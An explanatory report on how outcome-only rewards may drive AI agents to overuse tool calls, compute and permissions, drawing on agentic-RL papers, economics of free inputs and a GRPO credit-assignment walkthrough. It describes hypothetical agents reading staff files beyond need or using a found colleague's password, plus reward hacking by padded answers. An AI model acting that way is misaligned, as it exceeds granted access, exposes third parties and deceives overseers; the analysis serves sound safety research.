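# Outcome rewards and the overuse of tools, compute and permissions by AI agents

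## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, and reading their results. Developers often train agents with a reward that depends only on whether the final result is right. Such a reward includes no penalty for running a search, computing for an hour or using an administrator's password. The expectation that this training will produce agents that use every resource as much as they can combines several different claims, and it depends on words that researchers use in different senses.

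*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to answer questions with a search engine, and prints the model's full attempt at a question about where Clara Novello's father was born. The model first searched for the father's birthplace. None of the results gave it, but one indicated that her father was Vincent Novello, a musician. The model then searched for Vincent Novello's birthplace, found London, and correctly answered "London, England".

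Now give the same model two more things: a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, and an administrator account on its owner's computer network. Suppose the reward is 1 when the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 when it does not. The attempt could go in many ways, and the table makes up a few. (The wrong answer in it is an easy mistake to make, because the second search also returned a namesake, Vincent Novello Leigh Hunt, with Genoa as his birthplace.)

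| What the agent does | Searches | Administrator account | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches twice and answers | 2 | unused | London, England | 1 |
| Answers from memory | 0 | unused | London, England | 1 |
| Searches twice, then eighteen more times for confirmation | 20 | unused | London, England | 1 |
| Searches twice, writes a program to compare the results, and looks through the staff's files for mentions of Novello | 2 | used | London, England | 1 |
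| Searches twice and picks the namesake | 2 | unused | Genoa, Italy | 0 |

The reward depends only on the final answer. The four attempts that answer "London" therefore get the same reward, even though one ran ten times as many searches as it needed and another unnecessarily read private files to answer a question about a musician who died in 1861.

### Agents, rollouts and outcome rewards

A language model on its own only writes text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version, whose prompt Sun and colleagues reused. The prompt tells the model to write any search query between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, the program pauses the model, sends the query to the search engine, pastes the results into the text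 and lets the model continue. The loop runs until the model writes a final answer or reaches a maximum number of actions. Each such use of an external program is a **tool call**. One complete attempt at a task during training, from prompt to final answer, is a **rollout**.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, separates actions that fetch information from actions that change the agent's surroundings. A web search only fetches information, but an agent with an administrator account can do both. This is one reason why the number of tool calls alone is a poor measure of what an agent has used.

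In reinforcement learning, a model produces many trials, called rollouts. A scoring rule gives each rollout a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring rollouts more likely. Even modest experiments use many rollouts. Sun and colleagues describe a training run of 200 steps, with 64 questions per step and five rollouts per question, for a total of 64,000.

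An **outcome reward** is a reward that depends only on whether the final result is right. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) has a compact way of writing this down. A rollout is a sequence

$$y = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T),$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the tool returned, and $a_T$ is the final answer. Training looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest average reward over the training questions:

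$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(y)].$$

$R$ takes the whole rollout as input, but an outcome reward depends only on $a_T$. A larger $T$ does not itself lower the reward, and neither does an earlier action that is dangerous or uses many resources. Jin and colleagues used this kind of reward, checking whether the answer matched the reference string, and their prompt included the line "You can search as many times as you want." The only external limit on searching was the maximum number of actions.

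Some developers also score the intermediate steps, which is usually called a process reward. Outcome rewards have stayed popular mainly because they take little effort to check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes them as low-effort and scalable wherever there is a verifier, meaning a program that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such programs to train a well-known reasoning model. For mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule could check it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases.

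Outcome rewards are also harder to game than the alternative for many tasks, a reward model, which is a second neural network that has learned to grade. DeepSeek did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which the model under training learns to score higher without doing the task better, and because retraining the grader takes a lot of computing. *VeriGate* (2026) makes the same case for outcome rewards, provided the verifier is trustworthy. Without that condition, outcome rewards can be gamed too. Sun and colleagues report that when they first rewarded exact matches, their model began writing very long answers that were more likely to contain the right one somewhere. Their matcher was presumably lenient, since one that accepted only the reference string would not have rewarded these answers. They switched to a score that also penalizes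 superfluous words.

DeepSeek also suspected that human ideas of how to reason might limit what the model could discover, so it rewarded correct answers and a tidy format, and put no constraint on the reasoning. This is a sensible way to find methods that nobody has thought of. But when two methods both reach the right answer, the reward cannot favour the one that uses fewer inputs.

### What the agent uses, and who pays

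The inputs that an outcome reward leaves out come in three kinds, and they behave differently enough that lumping them together causes trouble.

Tool calls are the easiest to count. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) work with search engines and Python interpreters, the two most common tools in this research. They note that a needless call adds computation and delay, and costs money when an outside service charges per use.

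Compute is the processing that the model itself uses, which researchers usually measure in tokens and sometimes in time or money. Tool calls add to it because the model has to read whatever a tool returns. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined coding agents that feed the whole session history back into the model at every round, so the model rereads a long search result at every later step. But an agent can also use a lot of compute without calling any tool, by thinking at length.

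A **permission**, which security researchers also call a privilege, is a right to read, change or administer something. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, give an example from a personnel department. The task is to record that an employee has a new manager. One tool makes the change through the normal personnel system, which sends out notifications and keeps an audit log. Another writes straight into the employee database and skips the checks. A third uses master credentials to alter every corporate directory at once. The agent is authorised to use all three, and each would complete the task, but Parkinson and colleagues point out that being authorised to use a tool does not mean the task needs it.

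Permissions are an unusual input because using them does not deplete them. An agent that logs in as administrator a thousand times still has the account, and on most days nobody loses anything. The risk is that if the agent makes a mistake, or if somebody tricks it with instructions hidden in a web page, the damage can extend to anything it has access to.

For an agent in training, "free" means only that using more of an input leaves the reward unchanged. Somebody else may still be paying.

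During training, the developer pays for the agent's tool use. Sun and colleagues estimate that their 64,000 rollouts would generate about one search request each, at a total cost of $586.70 at a commercial provider's prices. They instead used a second language model to simulate the search engine, which cost between $17.70 and $70.80 in rented processors. For comparison, they also trained a model with a real search engine. They used the same reward in both cases, and it did not penalize the agent for searching, even though the developer's costs differed.

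Once the agent is in service, the user pays. Nobody is computing a reward any more, and the agent runs on the habits it learned in training. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) prices one query to Google's search service at half a cent and calculates that this would buy about 20,000 tokens of output from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A needless search may therefore cost far more than a lot of needless thinking. Bai and colleagues describe two common complaints about the pricing of coding agents: users learn the cost only when the task is over, and they owe it even if the task fails.

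Overuse by agents harms third parties mostly through permissions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to answer a simple question about a calendar. It could use a tool that only reads the calendar, or one with access to the whole workspace, including unrelated emails and files. If the agent uses the broader tool and something goes wrong, part of the harm falls on the people who wrote those emails, who had no say in the choice of tool.

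Some inputs are free to nearly everyone. Many search agents train on a fixed local copy of Wikipedia, where an extra search carries no fee and takes little processor time, so looking something up twice is not much of a problem. The same habit becomes expensive when the agent moves to a commercial search engine, even though the agent has not changed. Whether it is using too much therefore depends on prices outside the training run as well as on its behaviour.

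### Three claims that need separate evidence

The weakest claim is that agents use more than is worth its cost. This report defines **overuse** as using an input beyond the point where it improves the result by enough to cover its cost to whoever pays. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) instead count a tool call as overuse when the model already had enough information to answer or when the call added no new information. Chen and colleagues use the term "tool abuse" when an agent tends to make redundant calls although another method would work as well or nearly as well, such as running a Python program to add one and one. Such calls are also overuse under the cost-based definition, as long as somebody pays for them. The cost-based definition also includes expensive calls that help only slightly, which Zeng and colleagues' definition excludes.

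AI models do overuse tools in this sense. Zeng and colleagues gave sixteen models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each model tried every problem eight times without tools, and the problems it got right at least half the time were classed as "simple" for that model. The researchers then made tools available and let the models decide whether to use them. On the simple problems, the models made an average of 0.93 tool calls per question. Some of those calls may have been useful, since a model that gets a problem wrong three times in eight could benefit from checking its arithmetic. But an average of nearly one call per question is hard to explain this way when the models could mostly answer the questions unaided. The figure doesn't show what causes the overuse, which requires measuring how tool calls change during training.

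Maximal use is the much stronger claim that agents use everything available to them. An agent that is allowed sixteen searches and makes five when two would do is overusing search, but it is a counterexample to maximal use because it left eleven unused. Using the whole allowance doesn't prove overuse either, since a very hard problem may warrant it. To test for maximal use, an experimenter has to raise the limit and see whether consumption rises with it; counting needless calls under a single limit isn't enough. For permissions, the corresponding test is whether the agent chooses the most powerful tool available regardless of the task. Yang and colleagues study a milder failing, over-privileged tool selection, in which the agent picks a more powerful tool before trying a less powerful one that would do. This resembles overuse, and the agent stays within the permissions its owner granted.

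People worry most about the claim that agents seek more than they were given. **Resource acquisition** means obtaining compute, access or money that nobody provided for the task. In the Novello example, the agent might find a colleague's password in a file and use it to log in to a subscription archive of musical biographies. This could easily take fewer searches and tokens than an honest attempt, so an agent that uses few resources is not necessarily safe. An agent that runs a hundred pointless searches, meanwhile, may never use anything outside its allowance. Counts of surplus calls therefore reveal very little about acquisition, and a preference for the more powerful of the tools on offer reveals only a little more. The evidence has to come from settings where the agent can reach something the owner did not grant. These settings also need a clear record of what the owner allowed, because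 agents can exceed their authority even with tools they were given. A single incident might still be an accident, so evidence of seeking would need to show that the agent does it more often when the extra resource helps with the task.

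## What economics predicts when an input is free

Economics has a standard account of how much of an input a producer will use. Consider a bakery that rents ovens. A second oven lets it sell a lot more bread, a third somewhat more and a tenth hardly any, because the bakers and the customers are still the same. The owner does well to keep adding ovens as long as the next one brings in more than its rent. If $f(x)$ is the value of the bread that $x$ ovens produce and $w$ is the rent per oven, the profit is

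$$f(x) - w x,$$

and when gains shrink in this way, profit peaks where $f'(x) = w$. Economists call $f'(x)$, the value that one more unit adds, the marginal product. The rule is therefore to use an input until its marginal product equals its price. If the landlord stopped charging rent, the bakery would go on to the point where $f'(x) = 0$ and another oven would add nothing. That could be many more ovens than before, but a bakery only has a use for so many.

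### The same rule for a tool call

Zeng and colleagues derive the equivalent rule for an AI agent that can either answer from memory or call a tool first. They give each attempt a utility of

$$U = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda C,$$

where $R$ is the reward for a right answer, the bracketed term is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the cost of the attempt (in time, tokens or calls) and $\lambda$ is the weight on that cost. Let $p_{\text{tool}}$ and $p_{\text{mem}}$ be the chances of a right answer with and without the tool. On average the tool yields $R\,p_{\text{tool}} - \lambda C_{\text{tool}}$ and memory yields $R\,p_{\text{mem}} - \lambda C_{\text{mem}}$. The tool is the better choice when its figure is higher, which rearranges to

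$$p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{mem}} > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{mem}}).$$

The left side is the marginal increase in the chance of success. The right side is the price of the call, divided by $R$ to put it in the same units. The division matters because a search that is too expensive for a trivia question may be worth it for a medical one.

An outcome reward sets $\lambda$ to zero, which makes the right side zero, so any gain justifies a call. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a gain of one in ten thousand. They call the result "rational overuse" because an agent that makes such calls is correctly maximizing its reward. Only the person who pays for the calls has a reason to want fewer.

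Suppose an agent answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time from memory, and each search halves the remaining chance of error. After $n$ searches, the chance of a right answer is

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.5^{\,n}.$$

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1. The table tracks the agent search by search. It also shows the reward left after a penalty of 0.04 per search, and the reward with no penalty if each search slightly distracts the agent and lowers its accuracy by 0.02.

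| Searches | Chance of a right answer | Gain from the latest search | Payoff at a price of 0.04 | Chance of a right answer with distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6000 | – | 0.6000 | 0.6000 |
| 1 | 0.8000 | 0.2000 | 0.7600 | 0.7800 |
| 2 | 0.9000 | 0.1000 | 0.8200 | 0.8600 |
| 3 | 0.9500 | 0.0500 | **0.8300** | 0.8900 |
| 4 | 0.9750 | 0.0250 | 0.8150 | **0.8950** |
| 5 | 0.9875 | 0.0125 | 0.7875 | 0.8875 |
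| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.5996 | 0.7996 |

At a price of 0.04 per search, the agent should stop after three searches, because the fourth would add only 0.025. If a right answer were worth ten times as much, the relative price would fall to 0.004 and the agent should make six searches. At a price of zero, the agent should never stop, provided that extra searches don't distract it, because each one still adds something. The tenth adds 0.0004 and the twentieth less than one in two million. If the owner pays 0.04 per search, ten searches would leave the owner slightly worse off than if the agent had answered from memory.

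The formula for success predicts endless searching because the gain from each extra search keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. With distraction, a fifth search lowers accuracy more than it raises it, so the agent should stop after four even though searching is free. Distraction acts as an **implicit price**, a cost that nobody set on purpose. An outcome reward does reflect this cost, because distraction lowers the chance of a right answer. Economics therefore predicts that an agent will use a free input until more of it brings no further benefit, which means maximal use only if the benefit never runs out.

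The rule does not predict how many searches an agent will run when further searches neither help nor hurt, like the eighteen extra ones in the Novello example. An ideal maximizer would be indifferent to the number. Because a zero price allows pointless searches without giving the agent any reason to run them, something else has to determine how many it runs.

Price is an even weaker explanation for calls that make the answer worse. Zeng and colleagues found that access to tools lowered most models' accuracy on easy questions, and they argue that models underrate their memory and overrate their tools. This would be a second cause of overuse, because an agent acts on its own estimate of the gain. An agent that is right 95% of the time from memory, but behaves as if the figure were 60%, will make the first searches in the table for gains that mostly don't exist. Charging for searches would reduce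 their number without correcting the estimate.

The rule can stop too early when tools are useful only in combination. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many tools to give an agent before it starts work. Its one-step rule, like the one above, adds the next tool if the value it brings, divided by its cost, is at least $\lambda$. If a refund requires both the customer's record and the order's record, the first tool adds nothing by itself, so the one-step rule would stop before adding either. The paper therefore compares stopping now with the best result available at any later stopping point. Counting needless calls requires the same caution, since a call that added nothing by itself may have been needed alongside another.

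Prices affect which inputs an agent uses as well as how many. If a subscription archive raises the chance of success by 0.15 at a cost of 0.30, and a web search raises it by 0.10 at a cost of 0.01, then with $\lambda = 1$ only the web search is worth its cost. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent should use both, or the archive if it can use only one. Feng and colleagues prove that ranking tools by usefulness alone can give the wrong selection when their costs differ. They also tested a method that weighs costs, using simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. It cut the average number of information-gathering tools the agent received from 7 to 4.4, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

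### Why free information should never hurt

The distraction in the table conflicts with a well-known result in decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never lowers its expected payoff by making a free observation before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and describes earlier versions by the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson.

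A small case shows why it works. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that Clara Novello's father was born in London and a 40% chance that it was Genoa. If it has to answer now, it will say London and be right with probability 0.6. Now let it run a free search that points to the true city 80% of the time. The four possibilities are:

| | Search points to London | Search points to Genoa |
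|---|---|---|
| Born in London | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Born in Genoa | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

In each column the agent picks the likelier city. It is then right with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80, the same improvement as from the first search in the earlier table. If the search pointed to the true city only 55% of the time, London would remain the better answer even after a result pointing to Genoa (0.27 against 0.22). The agent would say London either way and its probability of being right would stay at 0.6, so the search would neither help nor hurt.

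Good's proof generalizes this. Let $f(j,k)$ be what the agent can expect to gain from choosing act $j$ in the cases where the observation has result $k$, weighted by how likely those cases are. An agent that doesn't look must choose one act for all the results together. An agent that looks can choose the best act for each result, and

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still choose the same act whatever it saw. The two sides are equal only when one act is best for every result, so looking could not change the decision.

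Extra options cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker, because it can ignore a tenth tool and do as well as it did with nine. The statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem about sources of information in the early 1950s. It says that one source is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker if and only if adding noise to the first could reproduce the second.

Good's theorem assumes that the observation is free in every respect, including the effort of processing it. It also assumes that making the observation doesn't change the facts on which success depends, and that the decision-maker draws the correct conclusion from whatever it sees. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the unqualified conclusion because it depends on these assumptions.

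A real language model fails to draw the correct conclusion often enough to matter, because it can't reliably set aside a search result once the result is in its text. An ideal reasoner would give the result about Novello's namesake its proper weight and be no worse off for having read it, but a language model might be misled into answering Genoa. Zeng and colleagues suspect that a similar problem explains the drop in accuracy on easy questions. The tool's output takes up space in the model's context, the text it works from, and may interfere with reasoning that would have succeeded. Offering more tools carries a similar risk, and Feng and colleagues list the added context and greater exposure to errors among the drawbacks of giving an agent too many.

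One could also say that the observation was never free, since it reduces the model's accuracy. Either way, a real agent's success can peak after a finite number of searches and then fall, whereas an ideal agent's could only rise or level off. The weaker the agent is at handling what it reads, the sooner additional searches stop helping, even when they are free.

### What people do when something is free

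Economists have measured how people respond when they can use something without paying for each unit. The most famous measurement comes from an experiment that the research organisation RAND ran in the United States in the 1970s and early 1980s. RAND gave health insurance to more than 5,800 people in about 2,000 households, in six parts of the country, and assigned each family to a plan at random. In one plan all care was free. In others the family paid 25%, 50% or 95% of its bills, up to a yearly limit of at most about $4,000 in 2011 dollars. Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2012) reanalysed the data in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*.

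People who had to pay 95% of their medical bills spent $845, or 39%, less per year than people with free care. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006), RAND's own summary, puts the difference at about 30%, and at 20% for people who paid a quarter of their bills.

Randomization did not fully protect these figures from bias. Families assigned to plans that made them pay more were more likely to refuse or drop out. Of the people assigned to free care, 88% completed the experiment, compared with 63% of those assigned to the 95% plan. People with free care also had more reason to report their bills. To test how much uneven participation could matter, Aron-Dine and colleagues removed the highest-spending 28% of the free-care group, which made completion rates equal. After this harsh correction, people with free care were still more likely to use some care during the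 year, but the difference in average spending was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that price affects the use of care than it is of the size of that effect.

People also used a limited amount of care when it was free. The figures imply an average of roughly $2,200 worth per person a year, in 2011 dollars. Most healthy people have no use for an operation, even if it is free. Spending on hospital stays varied little with price, which Aron-Dine and colleagues find plausible for more serious illness.

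The additional care was not necessarily overuse. Newhouse, Manning and Morris (1981) could not tell from their interim data whether people with free care were using too much or people who had to pay were using too little, and thought both might be true. Brook and colleagues report that later analysis found charging reduced useful and useless care in roughly equal proportions. Among adults, 28% of those with free care sought treatment in a given year for acute conditions where treatment is highly effective, compared with 19% of those who paid. For conditions where treatment rarely works, the figures were 11% and 7%. Charging did not worsen average health, but the poorest and sickest 6% of participants did better with free care on four of the thirty conditions measured, including high blood pressure.

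This makes the marginal rule less useful as a guide to policy. Under the rule, a producer drops the units that add least, which requires knowing which ones those are. Patients often don't know what a visit to the doctor will achieve until they have gone. An agent deciding whether to search again is in a similar position, so a price on searches might remove some that it needed along with those it didn't.

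*Consequences of a Price Incentive on Free Riding and Electric Energy Consumption* (Elinder, Escobar and Petré, 2017) shows more clearly how people differ when something is free. The study used data from a Swedish housing company with about 1,800 apartments. About 800 tenants had unlimited electricity included in their rent until the company installed individual meters and began charging them for what they used. The other roughly 1,000 had always paid for their own electricity and served as the comparison group. The tenants were not assigned at random, but the researchers had daily readings from 2007 to 2015, so they could compare the two groups' trends before and after the change.

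Charging tenants for electricity lowered use by about 25%, and the reduction lasted. That figure includes stairwells, laundry rooms and outdoor lights, which tenants could not control. Uppsala University's summary, *One in 5 residents overuses electricity at neighbors' expense* (2017), reports a 36% reduction inside the apartments and attributes as much as two-thirds of the total reduction to only 20% of the tenants. The average tenant in that fifth therefore cut back up to eight times as much as the average tenant in the rest. Once they had to pay, the heavy users reduced their use to the same level as everyone else.

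Most tenants used only a little more electricity when it was free. Once they had lit their rooms and cooked their dinners, they had little use for more. Heavy users account for most of the cost of a zero price, but an average would not show this. The same could be true of agents, where an average of one extra search per question might mean one extra search on every question or fifty on a few.

### When somebody else bears the cost

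Economists call the effect of insurance on medical spending moral hazard. Aron-Dine and colleagues trace the term's use in modern economics to a 1963 article by Kenneth Arrow, who used it to mean that insurance increases the demand for care. Despite the name, moral hazard does not require dishonesty. An insured patient compares the benefit of a visit with his own share of the cost, and the insurer pays the rest. The Swedish tenants did the same with electricity, and the landlord recovered its cost by charging everyone a higher rent.

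An externality is a cost or harm that someone causes but has no reason to consider, because it falls on other people. Under an outcome reward, every fee for an agent's tool calls is an externality, and so is the risk to people whose private files it opens.

Externalities can also arise between users of a shared resource, and ocean fishing is the classic case. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) asked why fisheries open to anyone yield so little profit. *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’* (Karpoff, 2021) explains Gordon's answer and Anthony Scott's extension of it. Suppose it costs 7 to send out a boat, and the total catch is worth 10 with one boat, 18 with two, 24 with three and 28 with four.

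| Boats | Value of total catch | Added by the latest boat | Value per boat | Catch minus cost of boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 9 | **4** |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 28 | 4 | 7 | **0** |

A single owner would send two boats, since the third adds only 6 and costs 7. With open access, a third fisherman still goes, because his share of the catch is worth 8. Part of that 8 is fish that the other two would otherwise have caught, but he doesn't bear their loss. A fourth can still cover his costs, and a fifth stays at home. With four boats, the fishing produces no surplus over their cost. Gordon describes this as the disappearance of the fishery's rent, the surplus that an owner could have collected. Scott explained the difference using the marginal rule. Under open access, effort continues until its average product, rather than its marginal product, has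 fallen to its cost.

Even here, fishing stops expanding well before every boat owner is at sea, because boats cost money even though the fish are free. Gordon's conclusion that the whole surplus is lost also depends on the fishermen being alike. Karpoff notes that when some are more efficient than others, part of the surplus survives.

The fishery is a good model for many agents sharing one database or set of processors, where each agent's calls slow down the others. It fits poorly when a single agent runs up its owner's bill, because that agent competes with nobody. The agent is more like an insured patient, since someone else pays for what it uses.

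### Rewarding one task out of several

An employer has the same problem whenever part of a job is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of factory workers who produce goods and also look after their machines. If the employer pays by the piece, the workers may wear out shared equipment to increase their output. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar worry about schools, where paying teachers for their pupils' test scores might lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

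In their model, a worker divides his attention between output, $t_1$, and care of the machine, $t_2$. The burden of this effort, $C(t_1 + t_2)$, depends only on the total. The employer can measure output but not care, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate $\alpha$ for measured output. An additional minute of attention adds the same burden on either task, but only minutes spent on output earn a bonus. The worker therefore sets $t_2$ to zero for any $\alpha$ above zero, however small.

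Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. A worker on a fixed wage does that amount and, because he does not care how he divides his attention, divides it as the employer asks. When the employer owns the machine and needs the worker to look after it as well as produce output, the best contract in the model is therefore a fixed wage, even if output is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as one reason why bonuses are rarer than simpler theories suggest.

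If correct answers are the measured output and restraint with money and access is the unmeasured care, the economic model predicts that an agent rewarded for correctness alone will show only as much restraint as helps it answer correctly. This prediction applies to the outcome rewards that developers use, but the recommended solution, a fixed wage, does not. If every rollout earned the same reward, the training algorithm could not favour better rollouts over worse ones, and the agent would learn nothing.

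Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss remedies with closer counterparts for AI agents. A contractor who owns his machine looks after it because he bears the loss when it wears out. Subtracting the cost of each tool call from an agent's reward has a similar effect. An employer can also restrict what workers may do, and in their model such restrictions are most useful where performance is hardest to measure. Setting budgets for agents raises the old economic question of whether to set a price or a fixed quantity. A third remedy is to divide the work, so that one person runs the machine and another maintains it.

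### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The human evidence comes from people who had other reasons to limit their use even when they paid nothing. A free visit to the doctor still takes an afternoon. Brook and colleagues report that participants who paid part of their bills had fewer days of restricted activity, a measure that includes time spent seeking care. Leaving the heating on all day eventually makes an apartment uncomfortable. People also get bored, and few would run an eighteenth search for the birthplace of a musician's father if they had found it on the second.

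An agent training on an outcome reward has none of these reasons to stop. The studies of patients and tenants may therefore understate the effect of a zero price on an agent, because their subjects had reasons to limit their use even when it was free. Agents do have other limits, such as a maximum number of steps or the amount of text they can read at once. But the developer sets these limits and can raise them more quickly than anyone can increase a person's patience.

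The absence of personal effort also means that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits access rights better than needless searches. Their worker neglects the machine because looking after it takes attention away from output. Skipping a needless search takes no attention away from the task, and is probably less work. But working out whether a less powerful tool would do the job, or trying one and finding that it fails, can use up steps that the agent could have used to find the answer. An outcome reward could therefore discourage restraint in the use of access rights, whereas with needless searches it only fails to encourage restraint.

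People and agents also differ in how they learn about prices. The Swedish tenants used less electricity as soon as they heard they would have to pay for it. An agent keeps the habits it learned when searches were free. Its owner can state the new price in the instructions, but whether the agent responds depends on what it has learned to do with such information.

Finally, the marginal rule describes an agent that knows how much each search is worth, but an agent in training has to learn this from the results of rollouts. In the worked example, the tenth search raises the chance of success from 0.9992 to 0.9996. Distinguishing that improvement from luck with reasonable confidence would take about 30,000 attempts with nine searches and another 30,000 with ten, in total nearly as many as the 64,000 rollouts in Sun and colleagues' entire training run. A perfect maximizer would make the tenth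 search for its gain of 0.0004, but a training run of ordinary size could hardly detect that the search had helped. If a trained agent makes ten searches, the tiny gain from the last one is probably not the reason.

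## How training on outcomes reinforces needless actions

An agent can learn to make pointless tool calls because the training update can reinforce every action in a successful rollout, including those that achieved nothing.

### One update, step by step

Most experiments on tool-using agents train them with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out the procedure, which has four steps:

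1. The model attempts the same question several times, producing a group of $G$ rollouts.
2. The scoring rule gives each rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean}(R))\,/\,\text{std}(R)$.
4. The algorithm applies $A_i$ to every token that the model wrote in rollout $i$. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in the same context, and a negative one makes them less likely.

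Text that a tool returned doesn't count in the last step, because the model didn't write it. Suppose that a model attempts a question four times:

| Rollout | Tool calls | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (one finds the answer, two repeat it) | 1 | +1 |
| B | 1 (finds the answer) | 1 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Every token in A gets +1, so the update reinforces the two repeat searches as strongly as the search that found the answer. The reward reflects only that A's final answer was right. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which actions deserve credit for a result, and GRPO gives the same credit to every action that led to the result.

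Rollout B reached the same answer with a third of the searches, and its advantage is no higher than A's.

Now suppose the model has learned the material, and all four rollouts are right. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) C and D were right without searching, so this group would be ideal for teaching the model to avoid needless searches, but the model learns nothing from it.

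Such groups become common as the model improves. If a model is right 95% of the time and each group has eight rollouts, all eight will be right in about two-thirds of the groups. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) uses a popular variant of GRPO called DAPO, which discards these groups and samples new ones. The discarded questions include the ones the model answers most reliably, where it is most likely to be calling tools it doesn't need.

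### What sets the direction

If tool use rises or falls steadily even though the reward is indifferent among equally successful rollouts, something else must be moving it. One way to see what is to multiply each rollout's number of calls, $c_i$, by its advantage and add up the results. In the first group this net credit is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4, so on balance the update favours calling tools. When rewards are either 0 or 1, the sum simplifies to

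$$\sum_i c_i A_i = G\,\sigma\,(\bar c_{\text{right}} - \bar c_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the last two terms are the average numbers of calls in right and wrong rollouts. The sign depends only on which kind of rollout contains more calls. Whether any of the calls helped is irrelevant.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proves a similar result for a common form of GRPO. The tokens that make up tool calls get negative net credit if and only if wrong rollouts contain more of them per turn than right ones. This can happen even when most rollouts are right. If three right rollouts make one call each and a wrong one makes three, the advantages are about +0.58 for each right rollout and −1.73 for the wrong one, so the net credit for tool calls is about −3.5.

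Early in training, updates are likely to favour tools wherever they help, because a model that can't do a calculation unaided succeeds mainly when it runs a program. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model went from less than one working tool call per rollout to about one, and its accuracy rose. A program is a sensible way to solve an arithmetic puzzle, so these calls weren't wasteful. But the same network answers every question, so a habit it learns on hard questions can carry over to easy ones, where groups without failures do nothing to correct it.

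Agents also acquire habits before outcome training, because developers often fine-tune them first on worked examples of tool use. In *PyVision-RL*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to analyse images by writing Python programs. They removed every fine-tuning example that had a wrong answer or fewer than two rounds of tool use, so none of the roughly 7,000 that remained showed the model when to answer directly.

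*Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tool use before and after each stage of training, averaged over five sets of mathematical and factual questions.

| Stage | Qwen2.5-7B: calls | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Llama 3.1-8B: calls | Llama 3.1-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.98 | 25.5% | 3.45 | 19.3% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 3.98 | 37.2% | 5.42 | 31.7% |
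| After GRPO | 1.97 | 38.9% | 2.02 | 36.4% |

Fine-tuning raised the number of calls, and GRPO brought it back down while accuracy continued to improve. Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and then trained it on outcomes, but their second stage raised calls from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. The two teams used different training questions and tests. Since both started with the same model and rewarded outcomes, the reward alone can't explain why calls fell in one experiment and rose in the other.

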